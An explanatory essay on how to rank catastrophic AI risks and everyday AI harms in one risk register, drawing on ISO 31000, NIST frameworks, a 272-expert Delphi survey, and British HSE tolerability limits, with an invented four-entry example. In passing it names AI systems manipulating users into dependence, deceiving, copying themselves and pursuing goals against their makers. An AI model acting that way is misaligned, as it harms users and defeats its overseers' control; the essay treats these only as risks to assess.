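# Ranking catastrophic AI risks and widespread everyday harms in one risk register

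## What a risk register does, and the two kinds of AI risk it must hold

A risk register is a list that an organisation or government uses to record the risks it knows of, rate them and decide which to treat first. Companies and public agencies keep registers for risks such as fire, fraud and cyberattack, and AI systems now need entries too.

AI entries are hard to rate side by side. Some describe events that may never happen but could kill very many people, such as a biological attack that a chatbot helped someone plan. Others describe harms that happen all the time and do little harm to each person, such as a screening tool marking down good job applicants or a chatbot giving bad health advice to a few of its many users. Nobody has the staff and money to treat every risk at once, so somebody has to rank the entries. Specialists disagree about how to do that, and even about whether both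 kinds of risk belong on one list.

### The columns and the steps behind them

Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, set out a typical register for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal body that writes technical standards. Each row is one risk, described in twelve columns. The first four give the risk's number, its priority, a short description of the scenario, and its category. In one example, building work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable and the company loses access to its financial systems. The next three columns rate how likely the scenario is, how much damage it would do, and its "exposure", which combines the two. The last five give the type of response, its cost, a description of it, the owner who answers for the risk, and the current status.

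Longer reasoning, including the assumptions behind a rating, can go into a separate record for each risk. For a risk that nobody has observed, that record matters more than its row in the register, because the likelihood rating is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

The steps for filling in a risk register are much the same across industries. The usual reference is *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that practitioners call ISO 31000. It applies to any organisation and any type of risk, but no one can be certified for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

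Before the first step, the organisation fixes its scope and its risk criteria, which set how much and what type of risk it will take and how it will measure likelihood and consequence. The choice of scope can exclude whole categories of risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore leaves bias and privacy, which the first edition discussed, to other assessments.

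The organisation then identifies its risks. Practitioners rely on checklists for this, because a risk that nobody lists will never get a rating. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled one for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Their catalogue ranges from training data to weapons, bias and the environment, and they warn that it is not exhaustive. MIT's AI Risk Repository is larger, with more than 1,700 risks from 65 frameworks, which is more than any provider could treat at once.

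The next step, analysis, is to work out how likely each risk is, what its consequences would be and how well the existing safeguards work. ISO notes that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining several techniques.

Most of the later disagreement is about evaluation, a step that the standard texts describe differently. In ISO's account, the organisation compares each analysed risk with the criteria it set at the start to see where it must do more. Quinn and colleagues have the organisation combine likelihood and impact into an exposure figure and use it to rank the risks against one another. A register can do both, but the results may conflict, because a risk can rank near the bottom and still exceed a limit set by the criteria.

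The organisation then treats the risk. It can drop the activity that creates the risk, remove the source, make the event less likely, reduce its consequences, share the risk through insurance or contracts, or make an informed decision to keep it. For example, an AI provider worried about biological misuse might withhold a model or filter some of its answers. The last step is review, which continues for as long as the risk does, because treatments can fail or create new risks.

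NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, arranges similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation writes down its risk tolerances and the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Under "measure", it measures the most significant risks first and documents any it cannot measure. The organisation therefore needs a rough ranking before it measures anything, and it has to rank the risks it cannot measure by judgement. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

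Large organisations merge their departments' registers and use the merged list to draw up what US federal guidance calls a risk profile, an inventory of only the most significant risks. Quinn and colleagues describe senior managers using that profile to choose which risks to address and where to send resources. A low-rated risk may therefore stay in the full register for years without the people who control the budget ever considering it.

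### What the ratings mean

*Likelihood* is the chance that something happens. ISO deliberately uses the word broadly to cover both measured frequencies and personal judgements, whether expressed in numbers or in words. The same column can therefore hold a rate counted from records and a figure that a panel of experts guessed.

*Severity* is the size of the harm if it happens; the standards also call it impact, consequence or magnitude. It depends on whose harm is counted. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. NIST's AI guidance counts harm to individuals, groups, society and the planet. The two approaches may give similar results for a small accident, but they diverge for a catastrophe, because a company's loss stops at bankruptcy however many people die.

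People who write guidance are working on this question now. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft by Witte (2026), would use registers for different technologies as input to one risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" among the fields to integrate, along with privacy and supply chains. NIST wants their risks expressed in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can divide resources among them. Those terms describe effects on the enterprise, but severity here means harm to people, whether or not the provider ever pays for it.

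*Expected harm* is probability multiplied by the size of the harm, summed over the possible outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

If an accident has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000, the expected harm is 5 + 10 = 15 deaths, although no version of the accident kills exactly 15. Organisations often rate risks by multiplying likelihood by harm in this way, but neither the NIST nor the ISO general framework requires it. NIST calls risk a function of likelihood and magnitude without specifying the function, and ISO lets each organisation decide how to determine the level of a risk. Multiplication is the simplest choice, but it gives a tiny chance of an enormous harm the same weight as a certain small harm with the same product, which some people accept and others reject.

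*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after treatment. *Tolerance* is the organisation's readiness to bear that remainder, and in practice it is a limit the organisation sets in advance. Quinn and colleagues use email as an example. Senior management might want the service to run for most of the day, which is a general statement of risk appetite. The matching tolerance is narrower and allows no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours.

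AI has few limits of that precision, and the most advanced AI development has no approved thresholds of the kind an engineer in an older field may be able to look up. NIST prescribes no risk tolerance and leaves the matter to organisations, sectors and lawmakers. *Framing Risk* (2023, revision in progress), the opening chapter of NIST's framework, does say that development and deployment should stop in some cases, such as when significant impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Observed and feared harms can therefore both be grounds for stopping, though NIST attaches no number to either. Gipiškis and colleagues think that deciding what is acceptable is arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, since it mixes technical and moral judgement. They add that, under the EU's AI Act, a safety team or its managers should not make the moral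 part of the decision alone.

### Tail risks and diffuse harms

A *tail risk* is an event of low probability and extreme harm, which here means an AI catastrophe. A *diffuse harm* happens often and is spread over many people, so each case is small or hard to see. NIST's definition of risk covers both, and NIST notes that AI risks can be high- or low-probability, systemic or localised. The two kinds differ in five ways that matter when rating them.

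The two kinds of risk differ most obviously in frequency. A tail event has usually never happened in the years on record, and then it may happen once. A diffuse harm produces cases every day, and its yearly total may barely change.

A single tail event may kill millions, while a single case of diffuse harm may be one lost job interview. Diffuse harms can still add up because so many people use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A fault that seriously harms one in a million of those users would harm at least 700 people.

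The evidence also differs, though not neatly. For tail risks there are no cases to count, only indirect signs. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests examine how much a model might help someone. To estimate the yearly probability of an attack, an analyst also needs to know how many people would try and how many would fail even with that help, which no test of a model can show.

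Diffuse harms can be hard to measure even when individual cases are known. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. Some harms are spread too thinly to show up in national statistics. If bad advice kills 100 people in a population of 100 million, the national death count will not reveal them, because hundreds of thousands of others will die that year from other causes. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

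Diffuse harms and tail risks differ in how much chance they leave to correct course. A provider that finds a harmful pattern in its health answers can change the model the next week and spare later users, though any deaths already caused are as final as deaths in an epidemic. With a tail risk, the first clear observation may be the catastrophe itself, and a society that has lost millions of people may not recover its institutions on any useful timescale. Some diffuse harms can also be reversed for the victim. For example, an employer or a provider can pay back lost wages if someone can find out who lost them.

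Risks also differ in who bears the harm. A pandemic started with the help of an AI product would reach people who never used the product. Bad advice and manipulation mainly harm users, who at least chose to open the application, although few of them could have judged the risk. Biased hiring software harms applicants, although the user is the employer. NIST notes that the communities at risk are not always the system's direct users, and that a harm may affect some groups more than others. Diffuse harms can therefore be unevenly spread, and biased screening is uneven by nature because it harms whichever group the software disfavours.

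### Four entries with one expected cost

An invented register for one AI provider over one year illustrates these differences. Its figures are chosen only to make the four entries equal by one common measure and are not estimates of any real risk.

| Entry (invented) | Likelihood in the year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Help with a biological attack | 1 in 20,000 | 2 million deaths | 100 deaths | $1 billion |
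| B. Wrong health advice | 1 in 1,000,000 for each of 100 million people | 1 death | 100 deaths | $1 billion |
| C. Biased hiring screening | Certain | 2 million applicants lose $500 each | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| D. Manipulative replies that make users dependent | Certain | 2 million users each lose 0.002 of a healthy year | 4,000 healthy years | $1 billion |

The last column needs two exchange rates. The first is $10 million per death, following the government practice of valuing the prevention of one expected death. The second is 40 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per death, where a DALY is one year of healthy life lost through death or illness. Together they give a value of $250,000 per DALY.

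Entry A then comes to 2,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 100 expected deaths, and 100 × $10 million = $1 billion. Entry B also comes to 100 expected deaths (100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000), and so to $1 billion. Entry C is already in dollars, and 2,000,000 × $500 = $1 billion. In entry D, each user loses about 17.5 hours of healthy life, which adds up to 4,000 DALYs over 2 million users. At 40 DALYs per death, that equals 100 deaths, or $1 billion.

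The two entries have equal totals, but their deaths vary very differently from year to year. If the cases in entry B are independent, the number of deaths will nearly always fall between about 70 and 130, because the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is 10. Entry A also averages 100 deaths, but its standard deviation is about 14,000. On average, 19,999 out of 20,000 such years would pass without a death from this cause, and the remaining one would cost $20 trillion. A provider could run for decades at entry A's level of risk and have nothing in its records to distinguish it from a provider with no such risk.

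Even filling in the row requires a decision. The likelihood for entry B could be "1 in 1,000,000", the chance for one person, or "certain", since at least one death is practically guaranteed when the average is 100. Both are correct, but a reader scanning the column would take them for different risks.

The four entries have the same expected cost, so the register's owner has no reason to begin with any one of them on that basis. Every procedure in the following sections breaks the tie. Sorting the entries into bands on a risk matrix, setting a tolerance limit for very large accidents, changing the price of a healthy year and lowering a guessed probability each favour different entries.

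There are four broad views on what the provider should do. The first is that it should keep one register and rank every risk by expected harm, whatever the source. The second is that it should keep one register but set separate limits, which a risk can breach regardless of its rank. The third is that catastrophic risks should have their own list and process. The fourth is that the division itself is questionable, because everyday harms such as those in entries C and D can build up into a catastrophe without any one decisive event.

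## The case for one ranked list

People who favour a single ranked list argue that a provider already ranks its risks when it divides a fixed staff and budget among them, even if it never writes the ranking down. Suppose the provider in the four-entry example has 20 people working on safety and assigns 14 to biological misuse, three to health advice, two to hiring and one to manipulation. Since the four entries have the same expected harm, this split makes sense only if work on biological misuse achieves more per person, or if the provider thinks 100 expected deaths from a possible epidemic are worse than 100 from scattered bad advice. Either may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot question it unless the provider states it.

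Readers of a written ranking can ask where a probability came from, replace it with their own and see whether the order changes. A single list also requires whoever ranks the risks to compare catastrophic risks and everyday harms on the same terms. Someone who speaks for rejected job applicants can ask why the applicants' losses rank below an event that has never happened, and a biosecurity specialist has to answer with an estimate.

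Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, apply this argument to AI. They note that NIST expects organisations to triage risks because resources are limited. They also read ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. This reading goes further than ISO's text, which requires no particular formula. Under the proportional rule, the provider would put five people on each of its four entries.

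### An official list without a ranking

NIST has already put both kinds of risk on one list. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), a companion to the 2023 framework, defines 12 risks that generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content, creates or makes worse. They include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as confabulation (the confident statement of falsehoods), harmful bias, and "Human-AI Configuration", which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement.

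NIST lists its 12 generative AI risks in alphabetical order. Weapons come first only because NIST filed them under "CBRN", the initials of the four weapon types. NIST doesn't rate the likelihood or severity of any of the 12, and suggests only that organisations may wish to allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of negative impacts. In the public draft of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* for generative AI, NIST asked commenters whether to sort the risks further by type rather than size, into technical faults, human misuse and effects on society. A footnote in the final text offers a grouping of that sort.

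Even without ratings, someone has to decide which risks go on the list. NIST included only risks with some empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. It included weapons information even though the studies it cited found that language models gave minimal help with biological threats beyond what a search engine did. A low rating based on those studies would soon have been out of date, because within about a year several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices with biological threats. A published ranking therefore needs a date and a schedule for revising it.

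Political decisions can also change a list. NIST reports that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change from the 2023 framework, which NIST is now revising. Removing a risk from a list ranks it below everything that remains, without anyone having to estimate its size. Advocates of explicit rankings object to this sort of unstated ranking.

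### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, attempted the comparison that NIST leaves to others. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the panel's anonymized answers between rounds. This is meant to resolve disagreements that come from misunderstanding while leaving real ones visible.

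The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. After the first round, the experts saw how the panel's answers were distributed, along with its anonymous written reasons, and could revise their own answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

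The 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository and included discrimination, fraud, overreliance, environmental harm, weapons, and AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert unsure whether a risk would be trivial or disastrous could put points at both ends. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments take cost-effective steps.

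The five levels were harder to describe because they had to cover ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The anchors for deaths and dollars were as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
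| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The money column has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found that too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion and did not add a sixth level to cover the gap, because they judged that it would burden the experts for little gain in precision. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between the two figures, but the scale does not specify one.

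The anchors also imply exchange rates between lives and money. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the figure in the four-entry example. The substantial level starts at a single casualty or $1 million. Saeri and colleagues accept that the anchors may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, although both death tolls count as catastrophic. They think a separate Delphi study would be needed to agree on a better scale.

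The team summarised each risk by scoring the levels from 1 to 5 and taking the mean. The mean is easy to mistake for expected harm, but the four example entries have the same expected harm and very different means. Over the study's five years, bad health advice (entry B) would kill about 500 people, which is severe and scores 4. Biased hiring (entry C) would cost applicants $5 billion, also a 4. Manipulation (entry D) would take 20,000 years of healthy life but scores only 2, because the physical-harm column goes no higher than minor when nobody dies. The biological attack (entry A) has a 1 in 4,000 chance of a catastrophe and would otherwise do nothing, so its mean is 1.001. A ranking by mean would put bad health advice and biased hiring at the top, manipulation well below them, and the biological attack last.

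This happens because each step up the scale adds one point, while the harm it represents grows about a hundredfold. Averaging the scores is roughly like averaging the number of zeros in the damage. That may be a sensible way to summarise a panel's views, and it stops one enormous guess from dominating the result. But anyone who wants to rank risks strictly by expected harm cannot use the mean score to do it.

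### What the panel put at the top

With business as usual, these five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
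| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a system acting against its makers' wishes. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors and falsehoods that AI systems spread unintentionally, so a diffuse harm is on the same short list as weapons.

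The means are so close that readers can learn very little from the order within the five. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, although the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Excluding catastrophic outcomes, the averages are about 3.1 for dangerous capabilities and 3.2 for false information. The panel expected false information to do slightly more damage in years without a catastrophe, and on this scale that nearly offsets its lower chance of causing one.

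Equal changes in the mean severity score can correspond to very different changes in expected loss. Moving 8.7 percentage points of probability (the difference between the two risks) from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises the mean by 0.087, as does moving them from "minor" to "substantial". By the money anchors, though, the first move adds at least $7.8 billion to the expected loss, and the second adds at most $8.7 million.

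A reader who sorts by the chance of catastrophe therefore gets a different top five. AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals or values, had roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe with business as usual, so it would replace false information on the list. Neither order is a mistake. A consumer protection official might reasonably use the mean, and a civil defence official might prefer the chance of catastrophe. The team published both figures and put all its data online, so readers can choose for themselves, which is much of what advocates of explicit ranking want.

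The percentages need careful reading because the catastrophic level does not require any deaths. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well overall. Another wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which appears to be the $100 billion threshold divided by the five years of the study. On that reading, a diffuse harm becomes a catastrophe if it continues for long enough. Other experts were probably thinking of a single disaster when they answered. The 21.5% is therefore not the panel's estimate of the chance that AI will kill a million people, and copying it into a register's row for biological attacks would be a mistake.

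The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. This does not imply that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the risks jointly, and one bad event could easily count under several headings. They describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

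### With mitigations, the order changes

In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. The chance of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, by 9 points to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and by 10 points to 7% for competitive dynamics. The chance stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

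Once governments and companies have taken the affordable measures, the panel's leading catastrophic risks include two that most people would not think of as tail risks. The experts' comments suggest this is because energy use, job losses and concentrated ownership are built into how the industry and the economy work, and so are hard to fix by changing a model. This supports the view that everything belongs on one list, because a team that had looked only at weapons and rogue systems could not have made the comparison.

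The survey is weaker evidence about which measures work, because it described the mitigations in a single sentence and experts may have imagined quite different policies. Large falls may also reflect higher starting points, since a risk that starts at 21% has further to fall than one that starts at 10%. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish this from a real belief that some risks are easier to treat.

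### Overreliance, eighth and twentieth

The team also asked the whole panel to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer agree on basic facts, and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 21.6%.

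Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth on this question but 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may choose risks that are prominent but outside their expertise, or that the severity scale may not capture something that worries them.

The second explanation looks strong for this risk. None of the ten areas of harm covers loneliness, lost skills or weakened judgement, which are close to the centre of the survey's definition of overreliance. One expert who chose this risk described a slow loss of critical judgement that "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse. Another, rating its severity, pointed to the cost of lawyers filing briefs with invented citations, perhaps $10,000 a case. The scale could register that cost much more easily than the loss of judgement. It would also have trouble registering the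 harm in Entry D, whose 2 million users each lose less than a day of healthy life a year.

The team drew a similar conclusion about the welfare of AI systems. The scale had no place for harm to an AI, so the team left the risk out of its main figures and warned that its low ratings should not be read as a judgement that it does not matter. Overreliance is less clear-cut, because the scale does capture some of its effects. Also, all 272 experts could name it as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity, and those who know the subject best may be less alarmed by it. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right, so a register owner who copied the 20th place would be assuming one of them.

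### Who did the rating

The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 120 for dangerous capabilities and 71 for false information. The panels overlapped but differed from row to row, so a small gap between two rows may partly reflect who rated them.

The experts were also partly self-selected. Some volunteered through a public form, and of the 826 people the team could track through direct invitations and referrals, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that experts who rate only their own specialism may be especially worried about it. There is no particular reason to think any overstatement was equal across subjects, and unequal overstatement could change the order of the list. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, so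 the list may also underrate problems that fall mainly elsewhere.

A ranking also depends on what counts as one risk. The team's example is an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Entry A would have the same problem. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, and splitting it in two would presumably give each half a lower chance of catastrophe and a lower place on the list. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of other harms. Any register faces these choices, but they matter more when rank determines funding.

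### From a list to a budget

A list like this one can show which risks a large group of experts considers most dangerous, and which ones a government or company may have overlooked. It can also help to find an owner for each risk. The experts rated the vulnerability of users and people affected by AI decisions at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, but gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore leave out most of the people the experts thought would be hurt.

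The list cannot serve as any one provider's priorities, because its estimates cover the whole world over five years. A high rank by itself also does not mean that a risk should get funding first. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well any risk responds to treatment or what treatment would cost, and they note that a severe risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix. Their public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, bases its call for stronger controls on the size of the probabilities, arguing that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. That argument would apply regardless of a risk's rank.

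Even if the provider instead ranks possible measures by how much harm each would prevent, funding them in order until the money runs out may not reduce risk the most. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that this method falls short when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated. He thought that they often are in practice, and that the scoring systems used in counter-terrorism, environmental protection and computer security generally gave poor advice as a result.

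An invented case with the same provider shows why. It can afford two of three equally priced measures. Filter 1 has a 60% chance of working and would then remove the whole of entry A, so it saves an expected $600 million. Filter 2 has a 55% chance of doing the same, so it saves an expected $550 million. An audit of the hiring software would certainly cut entry C by $400 million. If the provider works down the list, it buys both filters. But the developers trained them on the same examples, and filter 2 fails whenever filter 1 does, so the pair saves an expected $600 million, the same as filter 1 alone. Filter 1 and the audit together would have saved an expected $1 billion.

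Such correlations are likely in AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons work, so one change to the model may reduce several risks at once. An entry-by-entry ranking would undervalue that change, because it divides the benefit among many rows, and overvalue a second safeguard that fails for the same reasons as the first. Cox recommends choosing all the measures together, as an investor chooses a portfolio, to get the most risk reduction for the money.

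Supporters of a single list can accept this and keep the most important part of their view, that every risk needs an estimate on a common scale. They would only have to stop treating the order of the rows as the order in which to fund measures. The provider could see that the audit was a better use of money than the second filter only because it had already expressed applicants' lost wages and the deaths from an epidemic in the same unit.

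## The case for one register with separate limits

A common unit lets the provider compare lost wages with deaths, but the comparison does not show whether any risk is too great to accept. A ranked list can have the same order whether every risk on it is trivial or every risk is unacceptable. Ranking also lets the provider leave a small group in serious danger whenever the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

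People who favour separate limits keep one register, with the same columns and owners, and add a test that each entry must pass. For a catastrophic risk, the test is a cap on the yearly probability of a very large accident. For a widespread everyday harm, it may be a cap on the risk to any one person, a cap on how often the harm happens, or a right that the provider must respect. They then work on the entries that pass in order of expected harm.

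### What the British safety regulator allows

Industries that can kill many people at once already have limits like these. The usual model is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE describes three pure types of rule. An equity rule gives everyone a minimum level of protection, usually by capping the risk any person may face. A utility rule compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology rule requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

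HSE thinks each type of rule fails if a regulator applies it everywhere. Equity rules can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and technology rules would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. Utility rules put no upper bound on risk, although HSE thinks society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. The same criticism applies to a list ranked purely by expected harm.

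HSE combines the three by dividing risks into regions. An activity in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and the regulator usually asks for no further action. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that the operator assesses it properly, reviews it, and reduces it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

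Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator wrote for chemical sites and has since withdrawn, mentions a suggestion that an operator close to the limit might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. Costs and benefits therefore still matter, but only for risks that do not exceed a limit.

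HSE sets numerical boundaries only for deaths. Some concern *individual risk*, the yearly probability that a given exposed person dies. A risk of 1 in a million a year marks the edge of the broadly acceptable region for both workers and the public. The upper limit is about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. These upper limits rarely matter in practice. For example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers were killed at work in 1999–2000, well below the limit for workers.

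Another limit covers *societal risk*, the yearly probability of events that harm many people at once. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more often than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live beside large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The limit is therefore a political judgement about one place that regulators later applied to others. HSE warns that it may not be valid for other types of risk, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

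### Entries A and B under those limits

In the four-entry example, the biological attack (A) and the wrong health advice (B) each cause 100 expected deaths a year, but the limits treat them very differently.

| Limit | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable risk to one person: 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 80 million: well inside | 1 in 1 million: on the boundary |
| 50 or more deaths in one event: 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 20,000: inside | Does not apply |
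| The 50-death limit extended to 2 million deaths: 1 in 200 million a year | 1 in 20,000: 10,000 times too frequent | Does not apply |

Individual risk is almost useless for entry A. If the 2 million deaths were spread at random across the world's 8 billion people, each person would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in the attack. The chance of an attack is 1 in 20,000 a year, so each person's annual risk would be 1 in 80 million.

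Entry A also passes the 50-death limit taken alone, because it is four times rarer than the limit allows. But an equally likely accident that killed 50 people would pass by the same margin, so a limit at a single point is a poor test for an event 40,000 times as large. Regulators avoid this problem by drawing an *FN line*, which shows how often (F) events killing N or more people may happen.

The simplest way to extend the point is to make the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths. On the logarithmic scales that engineers use for these graphs, this is a straight line with a slope of −1:

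F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

For 2 million deaths, the permitted frequency is 0.01 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1 in 200 million a year. Entry A is 10,000 times more frequent. The limit is an extrapolation for this example and has no official standing. HSE assumed the same slope of −1 when it worked out criteria for chemical sites, but 2 million deaths is far outside the range the rule was made for.

Every point on this line has the same expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year. Entry A averages 100 deaths a year, so it exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000. Entry B also averages 100 deaths a year, but the FN line does not apply to it because its victims die one at a time. Supporters of separate limits intend this difference, but critics will ask why the same expected harm should be 10,000 times over the limit in one row and on the edge of acceptable in the other.

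The two tests cover activities of different sizes, which is part of the answer. HSE wrote the 50-death limit for one site or pipeline, and a country may have hundreds of those. An AI provider with 100 million users is a much larger activity, so a government might reasonably allow it more than one expected death a century. But the government would have to allow 10,000 times as many for entry A to pass.

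Entry B is not exempt either, because operators must take reasonably practicable measures even for broadly acceptable risks, and the number of users makes many measures worth their cost. A change that halved the fatal errors would prevent 50 deaths a year, worth $500 million at the example's prices. However, HSE points out that electricity kills roughly 1 person in a million each year and saves many more lives than it takes. A provider could defend a chatbot's health advice in the same way if it can show that the good advice saves lives.

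A low average can also conceal a much higher risk to some people. HSE's example is gas, which killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. Some of those at risk were tenants, often young, whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. The regulator responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. If all of entry B's deaths fell on 250,000 seriously ill users, their individual risk would be 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the upper limit for the public. The provider therefore has to specify whose risk it is averaging for the limit to be meaningful.

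### Limits for harms that kill nobody

Entries C (biased hiring) and D (manipulative replies) cause no deaths in the example, so HSE's numbers do not cover them. HSE's approach to hazardous substances offers a way to handle entry D. Often no one can work out how likely a worker is to develop cancer or asthma after years of breathing a substance, so HSE limits the dose instead. Where scientists could find no safe level, the 2001 system set a "maximum exposure limit". Employers had to keep exposure below this limit and then reduce it further, as far as was reasonably practicable.

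The provider could treat manipulation in a similar way. It cannot identify the users who lost 17.5 hours of healthy life, but it can sample conversations and measure the share that contain manipulative replies. A cap on that share would work as an exposure limit. Setting the cap would be hard because the provider would need evidence linking a dose of manipulation to a loss of health. For chemicals, HSE could draw on scientific committees and animal studies, and it still needed a separate committee to weigh the costs.

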